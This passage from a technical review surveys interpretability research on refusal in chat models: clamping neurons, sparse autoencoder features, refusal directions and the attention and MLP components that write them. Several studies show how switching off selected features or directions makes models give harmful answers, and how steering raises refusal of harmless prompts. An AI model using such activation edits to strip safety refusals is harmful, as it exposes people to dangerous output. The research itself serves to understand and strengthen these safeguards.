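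As a control, they removed the same number of random rows from each layer. For prompts about hate, the refusal rate was 81% after removing the selected rows and 27% after removing random ones, so the choice of rows within a layer matters. The intact model's rate was 48.8%, so even removing rows at random can reduce refusal. Removing the rows with the highest average activation lowered the rate further, to 12.4%. These results make the missing control in Herring and colleagues' experiment more important, although they switched off a much smaller part of each model, and random damage on that scale would probably have less effect.

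The hate and crime edits reduced accuracy on a set of maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and the models refused far more harmless requests that were designed to look harmful. For medical and legal subjects, raising refusal required removing so many rows that general ability collapsed.

Two of the successful ranking methods shared only 3–6% of their top rows, yet removing either method's top rows caused refusal. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to cause refusal when removed, but they do not claim that any one set is necessary. Because the removed rows work against refusal, the refusals must come from what remains. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence of where the obstacles to refusal are than of where refusal itself is.

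### The decision to refuse and its wording

A neuron could help determine whether a model refuses, or it could only make the phrase "I'm sorry" more likely when the model would refuse anyway. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in ten models that accept both text and images.

The researchers first looked for neurons that distinguished harmful requests the model had refused from safe requests it had answered. They then set each candidate to its average activation on safe prompts and measured how much this reduced the probability that the model would open with a refusal. A candidate passed if the drop was clearly larger than for a control group of 300 other neurons. To find backups, they held the neurons that had passed at their safe-prompt averages and repeated the search twice. In one Qwen model, the three rounds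 found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Some of the neurons found in later rounds may not be backups, because each round tested only the top 500 of about 2,000 candidates, and removing those that had passed made room for others.

The search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting them to their safe averages lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. The same procedure found at most nine neurons per model for harmful images, and their effects did not carry over consistently to new images. A short list of neurons may therefore describe how a model refuses harmful text without describing how it responds to harmful images.

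Those refusal rates came from a judge model, which counted an answer as a refusal if it declined in any wording or gave only warnings. Li, Zhang and colleagues also counted stock phrases, and compared the two measures:

ratio = drop in refusals according to the judge ÷ drop in refusals according to keywords

A ratio near zero means the stock phrases disappeared but the model mostly kept refusing in other words. A ratio near one means the neurons affected the decision about as much as the wording. The ratio can exceed one if, for example, some answers still open with an apology but then provide the requested content.

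On 472 harmful text requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Eight of the ten models had ratios of 0.37 or more, and Li, Zhang and colleagues describe these as showing an effect on the decision. But at the lower end of that group, most of the change that keywords detected was still in wording.

The ratio also depended on the prompts. For Gemma-4-31B it was 0.97 on these requests but 0.09 on a second collection, where keyword refusals fell by 23.5 points and judged refusals by only 2. The same neurons can therefore appear to be part of the decision in one test and part of the phrasing in another. This may be because some requests give the model several independent reasons to refuse, so it still declines when one is gone.

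The selection method is likely to pick a mixture of the two kinds, because it favors any neuron that raises the probability of a refusal opening. A neuron that only promotes "I'm sorry" would pass. Eswar and colleagues chose which rows to edit by their effect on opening words and scored the answers with a classifier sensitive to refusal phrases, so their edits have the same weakness. Directions can have this problem too, as the impersonal warnings in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* showed.

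### Switching off and clamping

Clamping a neuron means holding its activation at a chosen value, and switching it off means clamping it at zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into an average and the variation around it. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on harmless prompts and 2.4 on harmful ones, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the projection on r. Clamping the neuron to its harmless value lowers the refusal signal on harmful prompts by 0.2, which is the neuron's entire contribution to distinguishing them from harmless ones. Switching it off lowers the signal by 1.2. If refusal then stops, the cause may be the loss of a constant that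 the neuron adds to the signal on every prompt.

This is why Li, Zhang and colleagues set neurons to their average activation on safe prompts, which simulates a neuron that has detected nothing harmful. Herring and colleagues set them to zero, so their results show that refusal depends on something the selected neurons output, but don't show that it depends on how those neurons respond to harm.

Clamping a neuron far outside its normal range is a different experiment from switching it off. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 0 and 1 and each unit adds 0.1 to the projection on r, the neuron supplies at most 0.1 of a refusal signal of 3.0 in ordinary runs. Holding it at 30 would supply 3.0 and could make the model refuse a harmless request, while holding it at −30 could stop the model from refusing a harmful one. Both interventions steer the model along the neuron's writing vector,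 and almost any neuron that writes slightly along r would work. Interpreting the result that one neuron can be enough to control refusal, which Eswar and colleagues cite, therefore requires knowing how large the intervention was.

The table summarises the conclusions that different settings support if the model's refusals change.

| Neuron's activation | Change to the run | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
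| Its average on harmless prompts | Removes its response to harm | Refusal of these prompts needs that response |
| Zero | Removes its response and its constant output | Refusal needs at least one of the two |
| Its value from a harmful prompt, during a harmless one | Adds its normal response to harm | That response is enough to cause refusal |
| Far outside its normal range | Adds a push that no ordinary prompt produces | The push can control refusal, whatever the neuron normally does |

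Even normal values can be unusual in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although each coordinate is within its normal range. Clamping a hundred neurons to their values on harmless prompts while the rest respond to a harmful prompt could have a similar effect. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later computations ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways the model does not normally use.

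*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a test for the second case. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on all the ordinary prompts in their benchmark, then intervened on the models' choices of verb forms and pronouns. After each intervention, they ran the model again with every later neuron confined to the range it had shown in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer changed back, it had depended on abnormal activity. The test detected the planted pathways well when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but unreliably when only the combination of values was abnormal.

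In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention, in which an optimiser searched for an effective direction after the experimenters had excluded the one the model normally uses. The risk of such dependence therefore seems greatest when researchers search for whatever produces the desired answer.

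The same check would be useful for refusal. After clamping the proposed neurons, a researcher could confine later neurons to the ranges they show when the model complies normally. If the model started refusing again, that would show its compliance had depended on activity that ordinary prompts do not produce. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that clamping one neuron at a time changed the length of the residual stream by less than 0.5% on average, but activity may still have been abnormal when they clamped all the neurons together.

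## What sparse autoencoder features add

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features resemble both components and directions. Each feature is a direction, but it is also numbered and has its own activation at every token, so researchers can switch it off much as they would a neuron.

### Rebuilding an activation

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features on Qwen3 chat models. An encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature activations, and a decoder turns this list into an approximation of x:

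f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b_dec

The function σ sets every value below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Each column dᵢ of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features but reconstruct x less accurately. Some SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Either way, the reconstruction x̂ has an error ε = x − x̂.

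Like a neuron, a feature reads the activation with one vector and writes with another. Researchers switch it off by subtracting what it contributes:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

Switching off a feature differs from ablating its direction dᵢ, which subtracts (dᵢ·x)dᵢ from the activation x. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and activations of 2 and 1, so x = (2.6, 0.8). Switching off the first feature leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is the second feature's full contribution. Ablating d₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which removes part of that contribution too. If the SAE has divided the activation correctly, switching off a feature avoids some of the interference that superposition causes.

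That condition matters because SAE features are not parts of the chat model. The model has a fixed number of heads and neurons, but researchers choose the size of an SAE, and a different SAE may divide the same activation into different features.

### Amplifying refusal features

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked at which features were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidate features to a high value on 250 other prompts and chose the one that most consistently raised refusal of harmful requests.

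They compared it with a system prompt about safety and with a method that makes some attention heads focus on that system prompt. The table gives refusal rates on one collection of prompts, along with scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
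| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature, lower setting | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature, higher setting | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The lower test scores seem to come from forcing a feature to stay highly active, whatever the feature is about. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead of the one for refusal, some scores fell even further, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When they amplified the refusal feature, they found no case in which the model refused a test question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, it chose answer C far more often than any other. Reconstruction error isn't the cause either, since they added it back after changing the feature. A first test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same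 trade-off.

He and colleagues used a similar search to find one feature in each of two Qwen3 chat models. They tested steering with these features on XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the 4B model, steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95.0% and refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. Both increases were smaller in the 1.7B model, from 59.5% to 76.0% for unsafe prompts and from 4.4% to 9.6% for safe ones.

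Steering the 4B model with a random feature lowered refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2.3%. This control shows that the choice of feature matters, but also that the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model regardless of direction. He and colleagues scored refusals by keyword, so incoherent text would count as non-refusal.

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that amplifying refusal features is not enough while other features still support a harmful answer. Their method switches off the features that most support the beginning of the model's own harmful answer, and amplifies a fixed set of features that are more active in refusals than in ordinary or harmful answers. They tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as money-laundering advice presented as help with a film's crowdfunding campaign.

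The table compares the method with random features and three earlier approaches. In each row, the first three percentages add up to less than 100% because they exclude safe answers that did not explicitly refuse. The last column shows unintended changes to the model's output on prompts outside the safety target.

| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals | Broken text | MMLU-Pro | Unintended change |
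|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' method, adapted | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained vector in feature space | 78.4% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 5.6% |
| Features correlated with refusal | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% | 16.6% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
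| REINS, only on prompts flagged as risky | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

The adapted version of the 2024 method produced fewer harmful answers but no more refusals, and much of its apparent benefit came from broken text. Ding and colleagues also tested the two halves of their own method separately. Suppressing the harmful features mostly led to safe answers that did not refuse, while amplifying the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. Weakening the tendency to comply therefore evidently differs from causing a refusal.

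The method in the last row avoids most side effects by checking the prompt's features and leaving ordinary prompts unsteered, not by making the features more specific. The 90.3% baseline is high because Ding and colleagues revised the prompts until this model usually complied. On three public collections, the unsteered model gave harmful answers about half the time, and REINS still outperformed the earlier methods. But the main experiments used base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so the results show that SAE features can produce refusals, not that a chat model normally uses the same features to refuse.

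### Crowded features are easier to steer

Steering along one feature also moves the features that overlap with it. Khan and colleagues tested whether this overlap affects how strong the steering has to be. In each test, they took 75 to 300 features and found, for each feature, the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared that strength with the feature's overlap with other features in the SAE, measured by its cosine with its nearest neighbour or its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours.

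More crowded features tended to need weaker pushes. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.546 among the 73 features that reached the threshold. A correlation of −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always needed a weaker push. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the data, the correlation rarely exceeded 0.2 in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation ranged from −0.29 to −0.51, but close to the model's output it was too weak to distinguish from zero. The correlations in Llama 3.1 8B were also weaker, between −0.16 and −0.27.

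In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was about 0.01 among the 98 features that responded. Including the 15 that never reached the threshold raised it to +0.28, so crowded features were more likely to miss the threshold. Khan and colleagues suspect this reversal comes from how the Qwen SAE was trained, which left less variation in crowding, but the Llama SAE was trained with the same general method and did not show it.

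Khan and colleagues propose that overlap between features makes refusal easier to induce because the neighbouring features also promote refusal, so steering one feature pushes on several relevant ones at once. Overlap with unrelated features would not be expected to help. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with a refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. This comparison is partly circular because the refusal direction was the average of the features selected for the experiment, so a feature surrounded by other selected features would almost automatically have aligned neighbours.

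The result still supports a specific prediction of superposition, that steering along one feature acts partly through others. The effect is modest. Crowding is useful for ranking features by the steering strength they need, but almost useless for predicting the exact strength. Crowding in an SAE's list may also differ from crowding in the model. If the SAE has split one refusal feature into several near-copies, those copies will be crowded and easy to steer even if the model itself has little overlap there. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unknown whether crowded features, which need weaker steering, also disturb other behaviour more.

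### Harm features upstream of refusal features

Suppressing features gives better evidence of what they do in ordinary refusals. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) suppressed features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they selected features close to the refusal direction that had a large estimated effect on the first word of the answer.

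Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the lists for all seven categories. Suppressing the shared features led to harmful answers much more often than suppressing the category-specific features, which had little effect alone in Llama. Yeo and colleagues therefore treated the shared features as representing refusal and the specific ones as representing kinds of harm. The shared features resemble the common core that Joad and colleagues found across kinds of refusal.

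Suppressing the harm features lowered the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random feature sets a hundred times larger lowered it by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", also fell much further than with random features. This is evidence of a path from recognising harm to refusing. However, the intervention gave the harm features negative activations, which they never have in a normal run, and setting them to zero might have a smaller effect.

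Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the refusal features simply encode harmfulness. They trained classifiers to distinguish plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. Classifiers trained only on the refusal features labeled 85% of these requests harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for classifiers trained on the full activations. The refusal features evidently tracked whether the model would refuse more closely than whether the request was harmful.

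### Features that stay dormant

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models for small sets of features that refusal depends on. Their search had three stages:

1. They computed a refusal direction and collected the SAE features closest to it, adding more until switching them off made the model comply with a given prompt.
2. They removed features from this list in random blocks, keeping a block only if it had a large enough effect on the probability of "I" as the first word.
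3. They looked for further features that interact with those on the shortened list.

Switching off the features that remained after the second stage led to harmful answers on 33% of 861 prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Switching off equal numbers of randomly chosen active features did so on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama. The search therefore found features that affect refusal, but the lists differed between prompts. Together they contained 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, and Gemma's total is far too large to describe as one small set.

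Many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts for which the search had chosen them. When Prakash and colleagues dropped these features from the lists, the number of prompts on which the intervention worked fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama. This is surprising because switching off an inactive feature should have no effect. The researchers conclude that the inactive features switch on when others are suppressed and help to preserve refusal, much as self-repair does among heads.

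The activation threshold can make a dormant feature's response to the suppression of other features look more sudden than it may be. Suppose a feature becomes active when its reading reaches 1.0. If suppressing other features raises the reading gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, the recorded activation jumps from 0 to 1.1. A dormant feature that becomes active in this way need not be a backup mechanism.

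In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on the prompt's special tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the beginning-of-text token. This token comes before the harmful request, and attention carries information only forwards, so the features active there cannot have been responding to the request, even if later components used their output. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their own analysis because its unusually large activations seemed uninformative.

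The evidence that dormant features are related to refusal is stronger in Gemma, where they activated on a wider range of tokens. Activating them during a question about the benefits of meditation first made the model warn that meditation was potentially harmful, then made it refuse to answer. The same test in Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no".

For the third stage, Prakash and colleagues trained a factorization machine, a model that scores pairs of features as well as single ones:

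y = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ) fᵢfⱼ

Here y is the prediction of whether a prompt is harmful, wᵢ is the weight of one feature, and the product of vᵢ and vⱼ is the weight of a pair of features. The researchers added features whose vectors v resembled those of features already on the list. In Llama, switching off only the added features changed the outcome on 330 of 372 prompts, compared with 101 for features chosen by a linear classifier. In Gemma, doing the same changed the outcome on only eight prompts.

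Prakash and colleagues take the difference in Llama as a sign that refusal features interact non-linearly. But the factorization machine learned to recognise harmful prompts, not to predict the effects of interventions, so its better choice of features doesn't show that the pairs it scored interact inside the chat model. Switching off the added features gave more direct evidence of interaction. It lowered the activation of many features from the second stage, by 81% on average among those that stayed active.

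### Politeness, apology and the first word

A refusal direction may also combine features for different aspects of how a refusal sounds. Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it lacks the information. Qwen3-1.7B usually did this with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but sometimes confidently gave a wrong answer instead.

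Kazei trained a probe to tell these cases apart before the answer began, then compared the probe's direction with the features of an SAE. The direction broke down into features for hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the opening word "As". The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but its typical words never appeared in the answers. Steering along it didn't make the model open with "Sorry" either, even at strengths where the opening-word feature had its full effect.

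Pushing along the opening-word feature made a refusal opening the most likely first word on all 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. The feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to 0.25 with the probe's, yet pushing along either had almost the same effect on the first word. A direction that predicts refusal well can therefore contain many features that accompany refusal without causing it. But Kazei did not test the hedging, official and politeness features separately, so the evidence that only one feature matters is incomplete.

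Even the opening-word feature controlled only part of the decision. Only about one in three of the changed openings led to a complete refusal, and the other answers went on to state a supposed fact. Kazei got the same result by writing the opening words for the model without changing any activations, so the feature seems to act almost entirely through the first word. Kazei did not compare this direction with one for harmful requests, so it is unclear whether safety refusals have a similar structure.

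### What the list leaves out

Kazei's SAE accounted for only half of the variation in the activations it rebuilt. Developers had also trained it on the base model, while the experiments used the chat model. Important parts of refusal could therefore be missing from the feature list. The projection on a refusal direction r shows how to check:

r·x = Σᵢ fᵢ(r·dᵢ) + r·b_dec + r·ε

If the SAE's reconstruction error ε differs between harmful and harmless prompts, the SAE has missed part of the refusal signal. Adding ε back during an intervention preserves that part, so the model may still refuse after every listed refusal feature is turned off. If ε is left out, the model may stop refusing because that part is missing, not because the features are off.

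An SAE that rebuilds half of the overall variation could capture nearly all of the refusal signal or almost none of it. He et al. found that allowing more active features hardly changed the share of variation explained, but brought the model's predictions closer to normal when the reconstruction replaced its activations. Joad et al.'s more specific test is reassuring, but at the lower end of their results, a cosine of 0.85, about 28% of the rebuilt vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the original refusal direction.

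A larger dictionary can add missing features, but it can also split a general feature into narrower ones. In what researchers call absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of the general one in some cases where the general one should be active. He and colleagues suggest that both problems explain why their 65,000-feature SAEs were less reliable than the smaller ones on the outputs of attention layers. If an SAE divides one refusal feature into three equal parts, switching off one removes only a third of the signal, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it has no role.

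SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Some patterns are more stable than the individual features, since Khan and colleagues' correlation held in Gemma 2 2B when the dictionary was made four times larger. A claim that refusal depends on a particular number of features is harder to defend unless it holds across several SAEs.

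### What labels describe

Researchers often get feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which a language model describes the texts that activate each feature most. These labels summarise when a feature is active but do not cover its effect, which depends on the direction the feature writes and how later components respond.

Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found by intervention had labels about punctuation or programming, and only some had labels about harm or violence. The labels may be poor, or these features may support general sentence structure that the model needs in order to refuse. Three people assigned harm categories to a sample of features using the labels and example texts. In just 13.42% of cases, their majority judgement matched the categories of the prompts that activated the features.

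Testing the features' effects on output narrows the list considerably in some models. Khan and colleagues began with the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, only 75 of them changed the model's output by more than a small minimum when clamped, while in Llama 3.1 8B all 300 did.

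## Which components write and read the refusal direction

SAE features and differences in means describe activations, but some component must write the refusal direction r into the residual stream, and some later component must read it. Researchers have traced both steps, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether the component and direction accounts describe the same mechanism.

### Searching for the writers

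Siu and colleagues searched for the components that write r in four chat models, treating each attention layer and each MLP layer as one unit. They started with a list of all the units upstream of the point where they had measured r, and removed r from each unit's output before it reached the stream. They then took units off the list one at a time, always choosing the one whose omission changed the average projection on harmful prompts least. When they could not shorten the list further without losing more than 5% of the effect on the projection, they began judging omissions by the answers the model generated. They stopped when any further omission would have lowered the share of harmful answers by more than five percentage points.

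The final lists contained 10 to 13 units, or 28–48% of upstream components. In an earlier test, these units produced 88–101% of the full effect. The figure can exceed 100% because the full effect was measured with a different intervention, removing r from the stream at a single point. The lists produced 90–96% of the effect of removing r from the outputs of all upstream units, which is a closer comparison.

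At the start of the search, omitting any single unit made almost no difference in any of the four models, but by the end the remaining units mattered individually. The length of the list depends on when the search stops. Siu and colleagues tried stricter and looser cut-offs and got lists covering between 20% and 56% of the upstream units.

### Why half the signal has nearly the whole effect

The listed units write only 50–63% of the difference in means, measured by the additive shares introduced with the algebra. Siu and colleagues attribute the rest to omitted units that each contribute too little to matter alone. If up to half of the signal comes from elsewhere, it is puzzling that removing r from the listed units' outputs stops most refusals.

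A threshold could explain part of this, because a model that refuses only when the projection is above some level will stop refusing before the projection reaches zero. Omitted units may also write less of r once earlier units stop writing it.

Another likely reason is that the shares measure only the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas the intervention removes everything a unit writes along r. Siu and colleagues found that MLP layers generally write along r on both kinds of prompt, while the output of attention layers depends much more on whether the request is harmful. Suppose an MLP layer adds 1.0 to the projection on harmful prompts and 0.9 on harmless ones. It contributes only 0.1 to the difference, but removing r from its output lowers the projection on a harmful prompt by 1.0.

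The same reasoning would explain why omitting two of the MLP layers on Qwen3-4B's list from the intervention lowered the rate of harmful answers by around ten percentage points, even though both layers have negative shares. A layer that adds 1.0 along r on harmless prompts and 0.9 on harmful ones has a negative share, but removing r from its output still reduces the refusal signal on harmful prompts by 0.9.

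If this is right, the lists mix two kinds of contributor. Attention layers made the largest single contributions to the difference in all four models, so they do the most to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. MLP layers outnumber them on every list, but some may be listed because they add the same amount of r to every prompt. Like setting neurons to zero, the experiment shows that refusal depends on what these layers write, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on how they respond to harm.

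### Side effects of the shorter list

Removing r from fewer outputs should affect the model's other abilities less. Siu and colleagues tested this by building each intervention into the weights and running general tests. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU, all upstream units | MMLU, listed units | GSM8K, all upstream units | GSM8K, listed units |
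|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Phi4-Mini | −22.4 | −2.0 | −28.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-Small | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that the shorter list isolates what is specific to refusal. The evidence comes almost entirely from Phi4-Mini. In the other three models, the two versions differ by less than 1.5 points, and in two of them GSM8K scores are lower with the shorter list.

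The two versions also differ in which coordinates they edit, because the version with listed units removed r along only about half of the stream's coordinates. The smaller loss in Phi4-Mini could therefore come from leaving out some units or some coordinates. Leaving out units seems the more likely cause, since the omitted coordinates hold only 5% of r's squared length. If so, some of the omitted units in Phi4-Mini write something along r that is unrelated to refusal and that the model depends on.

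### Does refusal lie along a few coordinates?

Siu and colleagues also claim that refusal lies along special axes of the stream, because about half of the coordinates hold 95% of a refusal direction's squared length. The comparison figure of about 55% for a random direction comes from a short calculation. Suppose the entries of a direction are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep every entry whose size exceeds t. If φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ the area to its left, then

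share of coordinates kept = 2(1 − Φ(t))

share of squared length kept = 2(1 − Φ(t)) + 2tφ(t)

If the second share is 0.95, then t ≈ 0.59 and the first share is about 0.55. The first share was slightly smaller for the refusal directions. Siu and colleagues describe the entries of these directions as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails, including one to eight outliers per model. A few large entries would explain the small difference.

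Similar arithmetic explains why the masked intervention works. If the kept coordinates hold 95% of the squared length of r, the intervention removes about 95% of any signal that lies along r, whichever coordinates those are. Siu and colleagues also tried the leftover coordinates, which make up 46–49% of all coordinates, and got only 1–14% of the full effect. These coordinates hold just 5% of the squared length, so they should have little effect for any direction, but Siu and colleagues see the result as evidence that the large coordinates are special.

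The rotation control doesn't show whether the original axes are special either, because the rotated direction is almost perpendicular to r. Removing it had 0.6–11.2% of the full effect, compared with 97–102% for the original direction, but the effect should be small with or without a mask. To test the axes, an experimenter would have to rotate the activations too, apply the mask in the new coordinates, and rotate back. If the original axes are special, the mask should work less well in the new coordinates.

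Cheng and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they shortened their steering vectors in several ways. They kept most of the effect after dropping about 40% of the coordinates at random, or about 80% when they dropped the smallest first. If a vector's entries are normally distributed, about 60% of its squared length remains in the first case and 65% in the second. The effect seems to depend on how much of the vector's length remains rather than on which axes it lies along.

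The paper's best method chose coordinates by how strongly each one affected the output. In one case it kept 9 of the 3,072 coordinates of a vector for Llama 3.2 3B, and the rate of harmful answers on one test fell by only about 5%. Nine average coordinates would hold about 0.3% of the vector's squared length, so these nine must be unusually large, or later components must be unusually sensitive to them. This is better evidence for special axes than the 50% figure, though it comes from one vector in one model.

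### Head by head in OLMo-3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* scores individual heads rather than whole layers, which shows how many heads matter. It does this for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the template token where the model is about to answer. Each head's score is the amount it writes along the refusal direction r, adjusted for what it writes along comparable directions. The adjustment matters because activations at this token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions overlap more than usual.

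The top head supplied 11.7% of the total score and the top ten supplied 45%. It took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers contributed 38% of what the model wrote along r at that token, and their share was 30% in a similar analysis of Llama 3.1 8B. One of OLMo-3's ten strongest heads wrote against refusal.

These shares depend on a correction for OLMo-3, which rescales each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. The unscaled outputs added up to 3.05 times the amount they were supposed to explain, and applying the scaling brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 doesn't rescale outputs this way, and its contributions added up to within 0.1% of the expected amount without correction.

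To find out what the writing heads respond to, the experimenter swapped activations between matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's money and one for help with managing it honestly. Swapping only the part along a harm direction changed the refusal projection about a third as much as the full swap did, while swapping along random directions had almost no effect. The paper concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm rather than to moral content in general, because a wider set of moral directions did no better than harm alone. However, most of the effect came from something that neither the harm direction nor the moral directions captured. In Llama 3.1 8B, moral directions reproduced 85% of the full swap's effect, so the input to refusal differs between models.

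Attribution of this kind identifies which components write r, but it cannot show that the writing causes refusal. The link between r and refusal is less simple in OLMo-3 than in the models Arditi and colleagues studied. Removing r from the residual stream at a single layer raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. By contrast, building the removal into the model's weights lowered refusal from 25% to zero on another test. Later components may have written r back after the single-layer removal, but that would explain a return to 62% more easily than a rise above it.

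### Heads that serve two kinds of refusal

The heads that write r may not be specific to safety. Kazei's experiments on refusals for lack of knowledge did not show whether safety refusals work the same way. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the two using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, one prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model can't know, and another asks for the number of a private person in the user's apartment building. The two answerable prompts ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

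Subtracting the activations for each answerable version gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. In three chat models and a retrained version of each, the highest cosine similarity between the two directions at any layer was 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. The safety direction may therefore contain more of what the two have in common.

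The heads show a similar pattern in the retrained models. Most contributed little to either direction, and those that contributed a lot to one tended to contribute to the other. A smaller group contributed to only one kind of refusal. Removing the five heads most aligned with the shared direction lowered the projection on it, as in the earlier results on heads. Patching their outputs from refused prompts into answerable ones raised the projection more than patching random heads did.

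These experiments measured projections onto the refusal direction, so they link heads to the direction but don't link either one to whether the model refuses. Still, they suggest that a list of heads found using only harmful prompts would include some that take part in refusals in general.

### Estimating the direction where components write

Knowing where components write can also help researchers find a usable direction. They usually take the difference in means from the residual stream. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tests a direction taken from a component's output before the model adds it to the stream. The component was attention in Mistral-7B and the layer that takes attention's place in Falcon-Mamba.

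They steered both models towards refusal under an adversarial prompt, by the same amount for every version within a model. The table gives the share of harmful answers, which was 98% in both models without steering.

| Direction estimated from | Added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component output | Component output | 6% | 15% |
| Component output | Stream | 6% | 23% |
| Stream | Stream | 100% | 48% |

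It made little difference whether the experimenters added the direction to the component's output or to the residual stream. The two operations are almost the same, because the model adds the component's output to the stream anyway. The source of the direction mattered much more.

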